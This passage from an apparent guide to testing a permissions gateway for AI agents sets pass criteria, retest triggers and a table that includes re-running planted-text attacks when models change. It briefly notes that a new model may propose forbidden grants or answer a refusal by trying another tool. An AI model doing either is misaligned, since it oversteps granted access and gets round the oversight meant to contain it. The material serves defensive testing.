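- None of 300 randomly drawn attacks takes effect, and each of them works with the checks off.
- The gateway refuses at most 2% of 300 legitimate grants.
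- Half of all approvals arrive within 30 minutes and 95% within four hours.
- A suspended account stops working within ten seconds.
- The red team has no successful attack that remains unfixed.

The percentages and times are choices for the company, but it should set them before seeing the results.

Restrictions that pass a test once still need retesting. The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, attributes most authorisation problems to features that developers add or change in later releases. It recommends automating the tests and running them for each release. AWS recommends reviewing tool permissions every quarter and setting an alarm for sudden increases in refused calls.

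| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tool | Its risk tier, its own matrix, and whether it offers another way to change permissions |
| New role | A new set of cells for the role, including any rights it inherits |
| Changed limit | Parallel calls, large folders, and a gateway restart |
| New model | The planted-text attacks and legitimate tasks, with the model producing the calls |

The company should repeat the agent tests when it changes models, even if the gateway's code hasn't changed, because a new model may propose more forbidden grants, fail at ordinary ones, or react to a refusal by trying another tool. The change doesn't affect the 240 direct calls, which don't involve a model.
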